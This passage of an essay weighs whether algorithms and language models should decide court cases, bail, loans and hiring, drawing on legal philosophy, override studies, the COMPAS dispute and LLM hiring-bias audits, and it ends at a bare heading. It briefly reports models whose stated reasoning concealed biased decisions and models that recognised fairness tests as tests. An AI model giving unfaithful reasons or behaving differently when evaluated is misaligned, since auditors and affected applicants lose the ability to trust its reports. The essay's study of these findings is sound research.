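Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a machine whose rulings matched a good judge's word for word could not give a valid legal decision. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts everything a judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true answer is that certain strings of characters tend to follow others, which explains why those words appeared but gives Tom no reason to pay. The monster's printed opinion will contain excellent legal reasons, but they played no part in the decision. Afrouzi thinks that if a human judge admitted to deciding this way, Tom could reasonably laugh and walk out of court.

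The same monster could replace an economist without loss, because an economist's forecasts rest on correlations anyway. A judge's ruling is different because it tells people what they ought to do. Afrouzi claims that most legal systems require proper reasons (appeal courts regularly send cases back because the reasoning was wrong) and that we would be foolish to give up that requirement, though he doesn't claim that law is impossible without them. He says that many cases have no right answer in advance, so the outcome gets part of its authority from how the court reached it.

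Afrouzi's standard for human decision-makers is very low. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least an attempt at justification. Even a tyrant's whim is the right kind of answer to "why?", though a bad one. Juries are a harder case for him, since they give no reasons and deliberate in secret. He calls this objection powerful and isn't sure he can answer it.

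The weakest part of the argument is its description of the machine. Afrouzi limits it to systems that work by correlation and treats any other kind of AI as science fiction. When critics point out that a brain is only neurons firing, he answers that human reasoning takes place at a higher level than neurons. But a language model may also have a higher level, at which it applies a rule. If a model works through an argument before it answers, and would have answered differently had the rule been different, then saying that it correlated some text may be as incomplete as saying that a person's neurons fired. Afrouzi replies that the statistical process already is the machine's higher level, but he does not support this claim well enough.

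Oddly, Afrouzi's argument would exclude language models but doesn't obviously apply to old-fashioned software that simply executes a written rule. That software is the worst kind of machine at handling cases like those of the army truck and the widow, and language models are much better at it.

Tasioulas makes a more moderate case. He starts from the rule of law in a narrow sense, which requires, among other things, that rules be public, clear and stable, and that officials decide by them. Machines seem well suited to this because they don't get tired or take bribes, but Tasioulas thinks the point of the rule of law is to respect people's ability to reason about how to live, and that how an official reaches a decision therefore matters as well as what she decides.

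Tasioulas asks for an explanation that both justifies the decision and helped to cause it. An image classifier once learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. It was usually right, but snow in a picture is not a good reason to call an animal a wolf. If a second program had then justified the label by the shape of the animal's muzzle, that would have made things worse, because the muzzle had played no part in the decision. Tasioulas calls this kind of after-the-fact justification "fool's gold".

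Tasioulas then argues that something would be missing even if the machine's reasons were genuine. A human judge can commit herself to the law and stand behind her reading of it, and a losing litigant can value this even if he thinks she got it wrong. The people who built an AI judge are answerable for the system in general, but none of them has made a decision about that litigant. Judge and citizen also guide themselves by the same rules, and each can recognise that the other does so. Tasioulas concedes that judges often fall short of these ideals, and that in particular settings the benefits of a machine might still outweigh their loss. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a compromise in which a language model helps to write the opinion, while a human judge controls the decision and remains responsible for it.

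### Most cases are not hard

Hardly any decisions resemble *Riggs*. Lucy accepts that in an easy case, where the rule is clear and nobody disputes the facts, a judge can in principle deduce the result. His argument is explicitly about hard cases in appeal courts. Even a tax bill that takes days to calculate can be easy in this sense. Maria's loan application involved no open term once the lender had chosen its threshold. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator Lat says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket, and suggests that courts try AI in minor cases where all parties consent.

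Easy cases don't always stay easy. In 1951 the English Court of Appeal held that someone who carelessly makes a false statement owes nothing to a person who relies on it and loses money, unless they have a contract. Lawyers regarded the point as settled for about ten years, and in 1960 a machine would have classified such a claim as routine and dismissed it. In 1963 the House of Lords decided the opposite in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*.

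But a human judge in a lower court would do the same, because the 1951 decision was binding. The law changed because the claimant could take the case to judges with the power to change it. This supports a right of appeal to people more than it supports having a person make every first decision. Afrouzi thinks such a right would make the machines pointless, because everyone who lost could appeal on the ground that the decision had no proper rationale. But this follows only if his argument about validity succeeds. Otherwise a court could require an ordinary ground of appeal, as it does now.

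### Language models on the bench

Language models already interpret open terms, and at least one judge has found them useful. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, an American appeals court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom put the question to AI models, and in a separate opinion he proposed that courts consider consulting them about the ordinary meaning of words (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*). Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, object that the private interests of the companies behind the models shape the models' answers about language. Other judges are also wary. In February 2026 another appeals court repeated a senator's warning that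 AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how a model decides a whole case by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Comparing them shows which of the two factors changes the result.

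Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, without success. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it follows the legal rule and disregards everything else. The finding about the judges is less secure than the finding about the model, because there were only thirty-one judges, or about eight for each of the four versions.

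In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. The court must decide which state's law applies. Some American courts use a fixed rule, usually the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a very open-ended standard, such as which state has the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers varied whether the court had a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident took place. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and made some errors, even when they had a clear rule.

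These results challenge critics' claim that only a person can be guided by law. Tasioulas wants the law itself to help cause the decision. In the war crimes appeal, it evidently did so for the model, whose decision changed when the precedent was changed, while the judges responded to how likeable the defendant was. This doesn't prove that the reasons in the model's opinions were its real reasons, a problem that Posner named as one of the main obstacles to replacing judges in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

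Posner draws a conclusion less favourable to machines. Law students also apply rules rigidly, he said, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He thinks experienced judges know when a rule should bend, while models learn only from published opinions, which give the official account of how courts decide and omit much of how they actually do. He has a point, since applying the rule rigidly gives the wrong result in the army truck case. But sympathy for a war criminal is not obviously the same as insight into a rule's purpose, and whether courts should show mercy is a separate dispute.

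Neither experiment shows how a model would handle an unforeseen case. The researchers could mark GPT-5's answers as correct only because the case had a correct answer, which makes it an easy case in Lucy's sense, even under the open standard. A better test would give models and judges disputes like *Donoghue* that nobody has resolved yet, and have a panel compare the opinions without knowing who wrote them, as Volokh suggests.

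Still, the existence of capable models refutes the simple form of the argument's fourth step. It is no longer plausible that an algorithm can only count words, or that open terms stop it from reaching a sensible decision. Lucy is right that the law will keep producing new questions, but a machine could try to answer them, so he would need another reason to insist on a person. Experiments can partly test whether a model meets Tasioulas's demand for genuine reasons, and a model could eventually meet it.

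Afrouzi assumes that the machine's output is perfect, so better performance would not refute the argument. But the argument depends entirely on "correlation" being an adequate description of what a model does, which is far from established. No benchmark result could refute Tasioulas's point about answerability either, and his point is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a theory of how the machine works. But he never claims that answerability outweighs everything else. It would be a strong reason to have a judge decide whether the widow goes to prison for five years, but a weak reason to make Lat wait months for a human ruling on his traffic ticket.

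## The argument from intuition about the whole person

Deciding a traffic ticket doesn't require understanding the driver as a person, but many people think a job interview or a bail hearing is different, because a good decision there depends on what the applicant or defendant is like. On this view, an experienced official hears the hesitation in an answer, knows that a gap in someone's employment began when the local factory closed, and notices when two facts that seem harmless separately are worrying together. No data field records these things, and the official judges the whole person instead of adding up points. If this is right, an algorithm that replaces her will make mistakes she would have avoided.

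The argument claims both that officials know things the algorithm doesn't and that they are better at putting facts together. Meehl's finding that formulas usually combine facts at least as well as clinicians counts heavily against the second claim but does not settle the first.

### What a score leaves out

In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Pasquale defends holistic judgement in medicine and teaching. He says that people who want to automate these professions break each job into tasks, and each task into observing, processing information and acting. He thinks this misses how professionals weigh facts and values together and balance the needs of one patient or student against the demands of society. An algorithm also needs a goal, and professionals often disagree about the goal. A patient with a slight ache might take a drug, have physiotherapy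 or learn to live with it, and no measurement settles which is best.

The argument is most convincing when the professional and the client decide together what to aim for. It is less convincing for bail judges, because the law tells them which risks to consider, and for loan officers, because they work for the lender rather than the borrower.

Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that relying on algorithms changes the decision itself, because easily measured facts crowd out the rest. Their example is American law schools, which a magazine ranks by a formula. Schools have attacked the formula as crude and unfair, and some have withheld their data, but people still want a single list. Similarly, a lender who wanted to know whether Maria would be a good customer may end up checking only whether her 12% is below the threshold. Solove and Matsumi conclude that people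 and machines decide so differently that treating the machine as a less biased version of the person is misleading.

A fact that an algorithm doesn't measure, such as remorse, might matter because it helps to predict what a defendant will do, or because a remorseful offender deserves mercy. Researchers can test only the first claim, by checking whether judges who notice remorse predict better. Defenders of intuition usually make at least some claims about prediction, and researchers have tested those claims a fair number of times.

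### The broken leg

*Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) describes judgement using phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. One of the seven elements is awareness of what one doesn't know. For example, a skilled emergency nurse realises that a routine-looking complaint may hide something serious, so she keeps listening for information missing from the chart.

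Meehl accepted that people sometimes know a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the records used to build it, but a person knows immediately that one will probably keep him at home.

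The example is persuasive partly because anyone can check that the leg is broken, and nobody doubts what follows from it. A recruiter's feeling that a candidate "isn't hungry enough" may seem just as decisive to the recruiter, but others can't readily check it or be sure what follows from it. The practical question is how often officials are right when they think they have found a broken leg.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and an official reverses 20 of its decisions, of which 14 were right and 6 were wrong. She corrects 6 mistakes and makes 14 new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to 80 − 14 + 6 = 72. In general, if she reverses *k* decisions and *w* of them were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by *w* − (*k* − *w*), or 2*w* − *k*. Her reversals increase accuracy only if more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong.

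The algorithm is wrong a fifth of the time, so if this official had picked 20 cases at random, only about four would have been mistakes. She found six, so she probably had information that the algorithm lacked, but she still made the decisions worse overall. To break even, she needed to find ten, which means picking cases where the algorithm was two and a half times as likely as usual to be wrong. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, it would have to be ten times as likely as usual to be wrong in the cases she picked. The more accurate the algorithm is, the stronger an official's private information has to be before she should act on it.

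The break-even point also depends on what each mistake costs. Maria's lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If a loan officer turns down people the software approved, she raises profits as long as more than one in five of them would have defaulted, so she can be wrong about most of them and still be useful. If she approves people the software refused, she raises profits only if more than four in five of them repay.

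### Do overrides help?

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test, an online questionnaire, rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they preferred. Once the test was in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and left an applicant with a better colour unhired.

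The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This matters a lot to these firms because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in location and applicants. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

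To test whether those managers could see that their green applicants were weaker than the colour suggested, Hoffman and colleagues looked at high scorers whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the reds. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, an estimate too noisy to show much. In the firms that supplied output data, managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers either. The study was not an experiment, and the data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be green applicants who turned the job down. But the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely.

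In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation, which they could ignore. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Overriding the algorithm out of strictness isn't a prediction error, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. As in New York, cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

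The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges can spot decisive facts that the algorithm misses.

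The better and worse judges had similar experience, overrode the algorithm about as often and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they used other information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after handling the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Their release rate for other defendants then fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

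The researchers' estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the skilled ones, so it would be hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. The one visible difference in background was that the better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is hardly enough to select them by.

The judges in this study generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself usually lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video. The study therefore doesn't test the value of meeting someone face to face, and the judges might have learned more from a longer conversation. The New York judges did see defendants in court, though, and a model of their decisions that used only the records still did better than they did.

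### Where discretion has helped

Some lenders have benefited from human judgement. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with lenders who used a company's machine-generated credit scores. Half of the lenders got a slider that let them keep the machine's calculation but adjust the score when they knew something about the customer. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that when lenders departed from the recommended credit line, late payments fell more and customers placed bigger orders.

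Loan officers may also do better when they question an algorithm's recommendations. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers whom the researchers encouraged to evaluate the AI's advice critically made more accurate decisions than those who tended to accept it.

People did much worse when they had to do the whole job. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a large car lender, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complicated ones, where a believer in intuition would expect them to do better. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of what looks like poor judgement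 may be the result of poor incentives.

The best evidence for something like Pasquale's view comes from *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), a study of a randomised trial at Georgia State University. Specially trained advisers used algorithmic warnings to find students who needed help, and after six years the graduation rate of students in the programme was 7% higher. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings, and the researchers tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later results in ways that the algorithm's data couldn't explain. They estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly based on context the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes mention factors such as money problems and personal circumstances.

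This evidence is only suggestive. Passing the researchers' test is necessary but not sufficient to show that advice is skilled, and Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with a significant benefit. Still, the advisers had advantages that bail judges lack. They met students regularly, the students had good reason to be honest with them, and the advisers chose among twenty kinds of help instead of between release and jail.

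### How much of intuition is a rule?

An official may feel that she is judging the whole person when she is relying on a few facts in the file. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, studied a large American bank whose managers could change a scorecard's rating of a business borrower. Using 37,449 ratings, they trained algorithms that reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, mostly from financial figures, but they didn't test whether the managers' changes were right. Some of the data were "soft" information, such as how well the business was run, which presumably came from somebody's judgement. The algorithms could copy how managers weighed the facts, but may still have needed people to notice some of them.

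Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, examined the same question using the records of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each of 22,361 misdemeanour cases, a magistrate decided whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require money first. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for small decision trees (short series of questions about things like age and earlier warrants) that matched the magistrate's choices. About 18% of decisions did not fit any good tree. Among the rest, a tree no more than five questions deep matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

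Those percentages overstate how well the trees explain the magistrates' decisions. The researchers had already removed the decisions that no good tree explained. And because magistrates required money in 82.5% of cases, a rule of always requiring it would match most decisions without explaining anything. On a measure that corrects for this imbalance, the trees for the four magistrates whose results the paper gives in detail scored between 75% and 93%. Simple rules therefore capture much, but not all, of what these magistrates do.

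The researchers read the records of 100 of the decisions that fitted no tree and traced every one to an error on a form, missing information from another county, or details of the case that the data left out. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two other men faced the same charge of family assault and looked alike in the data, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit his three-month-old child. Only the first was released on a promise. These are genuine broken-leg cases, and an algorithm with only the court data would have treated the two men alike.

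The same magistrates were also inconsistent. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate's decision matched her own earlier one 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Missing details should lower both figures by roughly the same amount, so most of the gap probably comes from who was deciding. Manchanda and colleagues don't want to replace the magistrates. They think people must be available to correct mistakes when the data are wrong or a case is unusual, which is a narrower job than deciding every case.

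### Machines that ask and read

Finding out facts that no form records takes a conversation, and until recently that required a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether a machine could hold the conversation. Their experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

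Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. People who accepted an offer after an AI interview were also 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be there a month later, which suggests that the extra offers didn't come only from recruiters becoming less strict. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the hires were no less productive. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI.

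The AI covered more topics on average and was more consistent across interviews, while still responding to what each person said. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test when they hadn't conducted the interview themselves. Meehl would probably have approved of this shift, and it may partly explain why the hires lasted.

Five per cent of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and 7% of interviews had technical faults. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended. The experiment shows that a machine can gather information about a person, but people made all the hiring decisions, so it didn't test whether a machine can also do the intuitive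 official's job of deciding.

Language models could take on more of the other half, because they can read what officials write down. The magistrates in Harris County had noted on their forms the custody elsewhere and the violence of the second assault. Loan officers also record such details. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, study a lender where an AI model processes small-business applications and officers make the final decision. According to *Discussion*, a conference commentary on the paper, the officers' comments cover subjects such as business prospects, family support and the story behind a lawsuit. A model that reads these comments has much of the private information that used to justify an override.

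This considerably weakens the argument from intuition, at least as a claim about what information machines can use. A model still can't use what nobody wrote down, and someone has to think of asking the defendant why he missed court. A formula is also consistent partly because it uses only fixed inputs, whereas a model given the whole file might put weight on a vivid but irrelevant detail, as the worse bail judges did. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o's decisions didn't depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic, which is mildly reassuring, but one simulated appeal can't settle the question. A court could test a model the way it should test a human official, by letting it revise the score in past cases and checking whether more than half of the decisions it reversed had been wrong.

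Until then, private information is most likely to outweigh human inconsistency when an official can name the fact, someone else can check it, and its bearing on the outcome is obvious. An example is the fact that a defendant missed court because he was in another jail. A bad feeling about a defendant doesn't meet these conditions, and the evidence from hiring and bail suggests that officials act on such feelings far too often. Knowing someone for longer may justify more trust in a judgement that is hard to put into words, as it seems to for the college advisers, but few people who decide on loans, jobs or bail know the person that well.

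Solove and Matsumi's worry about crowding out still applies when machines can read prose. The recruitment firm judged its hires by whether they started work and stayed a month, and it would judge an AI recruiter by those same results. The AI recruiter would have little reason to use anything it learned about an applicant's character that didn't affect them.

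## The argument from algorithmic bias

Judging hires by whether they stay a month may be unfair to some applicants. Someone with a long commute or a sick parent is more likely to leave early, however well she does the job, so an algorithm that predicts who will stay gives people like her low scores. If most of them belong to one sex or ethnic group, that group scores lower on average. This is algorithmic bias, a systematic disadvantage that an algorithm's errors or outputs impose on a group. It differs from statistical bias because an algorithm can be right on average while its mistakes fall mostly on one group.

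Critics conclude that algorithms should not replace people, because algorithms copy past unfairness and spread it further while looking neutral. Defenders answer that people are biased too, and that bias is easier to detect and correct in an algorithm than in a person.

### How bias gets in

An algorithm can be biased before anyone collects any data, because somebody has to choose the outcome it predicts. Courts can't observe every crime that people commit after release, so risk tools usually predict arrests. Suppose a fifth of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch half of these reoffenders, but they catch only a quarter in the second. Then 10% of the people released in the first neighbourhood are arrested again, compared with 5% in the second. An algorithm could predict these arrests correctly and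 still make the first group look twice as dangerous. Checking its predictions against later arrests wouldn't expose the mistake, because those arrests depend on the same policing.

The examples an algorithm learns from can also be biased. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that had too many applicants in the 1980s and built a program to sort them, using its own past admissions as examples. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced this bias. In other cases the sample is unrepresentative. The first version of the LSI-R, another risk tool used in criminal justice, relied mainly on data about white offenders and predicted less well for black and Latino ones.

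Deleting race and sex from the data rarely solves the problem, because other facts act as proxies for them. An address can reveal someone's ethnicity, and a gap in employment can reveal an illness. A lender can't simply delete every proxy, because many are also legitimate evidence of whether a borrower will repay.

Finally, an algorithm's decisions can become the data for its next version. From 2015 the British Home Office sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that rated each one green, amber or red, partly by the applicant's nationality. Caseworkers made every decision, but they examined red applications more closely and refused more of them. The charity Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal campaign group Foxglove challenged the tool in court. They argued that these refusals fed into the statistics used to mark a nationality as risky. The Home Office withdrew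 the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, and promised a redesign without accepting the allegations.

Suppose visitors from two countries are equally honest, but one country starts with a red rating by accident. Officers look harder at its applicants and refuse 20% of them instead of 10%. In the next year's figures, its refusal rate is twice the other country's, so it stays red. Nobody finds out whether the extra people refused would have broken the rules, so nothing in the data corrects the rating. Having a human make the final decision doesn't break this feedback loop, because the officers' refusals keep it going.

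### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as higher-risk. It checked who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had higher-risk scores. Among those who had reoffended, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low-risk scores. Both kinds of mistake favoured white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people.

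Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant much the same for both races. In ProPublica's data, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score had reoffended. If these figures had been far apart, a judge would have had reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how this is possible with an equation that holds for any yes/no prediction:

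FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The symbols have these meanings within any one group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

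Northpointe had compared PPVs, while ProPublica had compared FPRs and FNRs. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool labels 60% of them, or 300, high-risk. Because the PPV is 0.6, these 300 are 60% of everyone labelled high-risk, so the tool also gives that label to 200 people who don't reoffend. They are 40% of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the FPR is 0.4.

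In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend, and the tool correctly labels 180 of them. By the same reasoning, it wrongly labels another 120 people. But 700 people in this group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is only about 17%. The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get it in the first group as in the second.

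In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If we put these base rates and the published PPVs and FNRs into the equation, we get false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. No adjustment to COMPAS could have made the PPV and both error rates equal across races while the base rates differed.

Equal error rates would make the label less reliable in the second group than in the first. If the tool in the example also had an FPR of 40% in the second group, it would wrongly label 280 people there, and only 39% of those labelled would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first group. But unequal error rates would harm the first group under a policy Chouldechova considers, which gives people with a high-risk label a longer sentence. If the label added twelve months, people who would not have reoffended would serve 4.8 extra months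 on average in the first group and about 2.1 in the second. If the label led to extra help instead, the same imbalance might benefit the first group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same chance of reoffending in each group, the average score of reoffenders should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and they can approximately hold only if one of those cases is approximately true. They note that the result also applies when people assign the scores.

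People can also wrongly predict reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, the average volunteer about 62%, and groups of volunteers voting together about 67%. The comparison may overstate people's relative accuracy, because a later replication found that algorithms had a clearer advantage when fewer defendants reoffended. Even when the descriptions left out race, the groups' false positive rate was 37% for black defendants and 27% for white ones, a smaller gap than COMPAS's.

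A weakness in Northpointe's defence is that "reoffending" in this dispute means being caught, so some of the difference in base rates may come from policing. If so, a score with the same predictive value for both races may still overstate how dangerous black defendants are.

### Why an algorithm is easier to question

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein 2019) gives the best reply to the critics. A recruiter accused of preferring men can lie about why she chose one candidate over another, and she may not know the reason herself. An investigator can't test her by having her judge the same woman again as a man, because she would remember the first time. But he can change the sex on an application, run an algorithm again and compare the scores, without having to understand the code.

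The paper distinguishes the program that scores applicants from the program that used past data to produce it. People made several choices when they set up the second program, including which outcome to predict, which facts to use and which past cases to learn from. If they kept records, the investigator can examine each choice separately, and may find that women get lower scores because the employer chose a bad measure of success, or because women had fewer opportunities before they applied. These explanations call for different remedies, and they are very hard to separate in a recruiter's judgment.

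Sometimes the remedy for bias is to give the algorithm data on race. Suppose some teachers write weaker recommendations for black students than the students deserve. A college's algorithm that has data on race can detect that black students do better than their letters predicted and raise their scores. A rule that hides race from the algorithm would prevent this adjustment and preserve the teachers' bias. Discrimination law often restricts such uses of race, though, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say it is not entirely clear how the law would treat this one.

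They also insist that all of these benefits depend on organisations storing the training data and every part of the algorithm, and letting others examine and experiment with them. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

### Language models that rank CVs

Researchers have tested language models this way by changing only the name on a CV, and they can compare the results with those for human recruiters. In a large field experiment at 108 American companies, recruiters contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively black names.

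Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on fourteen language models, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, a slightly larger gap than the human one. Of the thirteen models from 2024 or later, nine favoured black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. As Gao and colleagues say, a preference for either group is unfair, but these results suggest that developers can change a model's bias a great deal within a few years.

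A simple test can miss bias that appears in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, and the models complied in a simple test. But when the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Bias could also appear when a CV omitted the candidate's name but mentioned a historically black college. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the bias and justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms.

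Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy with no human equivalent. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average numbers for texts about black and white people and used the difference to find the direction in which the model represents race. They then shifted the model's representation of every CV to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for sex. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1, with little loss of the model's general ability.

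The latest audits have mostly found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference by race or sex after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic difference they measured. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

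*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a less reassuring result from tests of six models that anyone can download. The models gave women lower recommendation scores when a job advert used assertive language, and gave non-white candidates lower scores when the wording was subtly exclusionary. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's sex or race. This may explain part of the conflict with the other audits, which mostly signalled race and sex through names.

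Taken together, the audits don't support the claim that language models inevitably discriminate against black or female applicants. But they mostly concern race and sex, not age or disability, and they test general-purpose models rather than the products that employers buy. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models nearly always recognised obvious fairness tests as tests, so good behaviour in them may not carry over to real hiring. The best evidence would come from real applications, which vendors and employers control.

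### *Mobley v. Workday*

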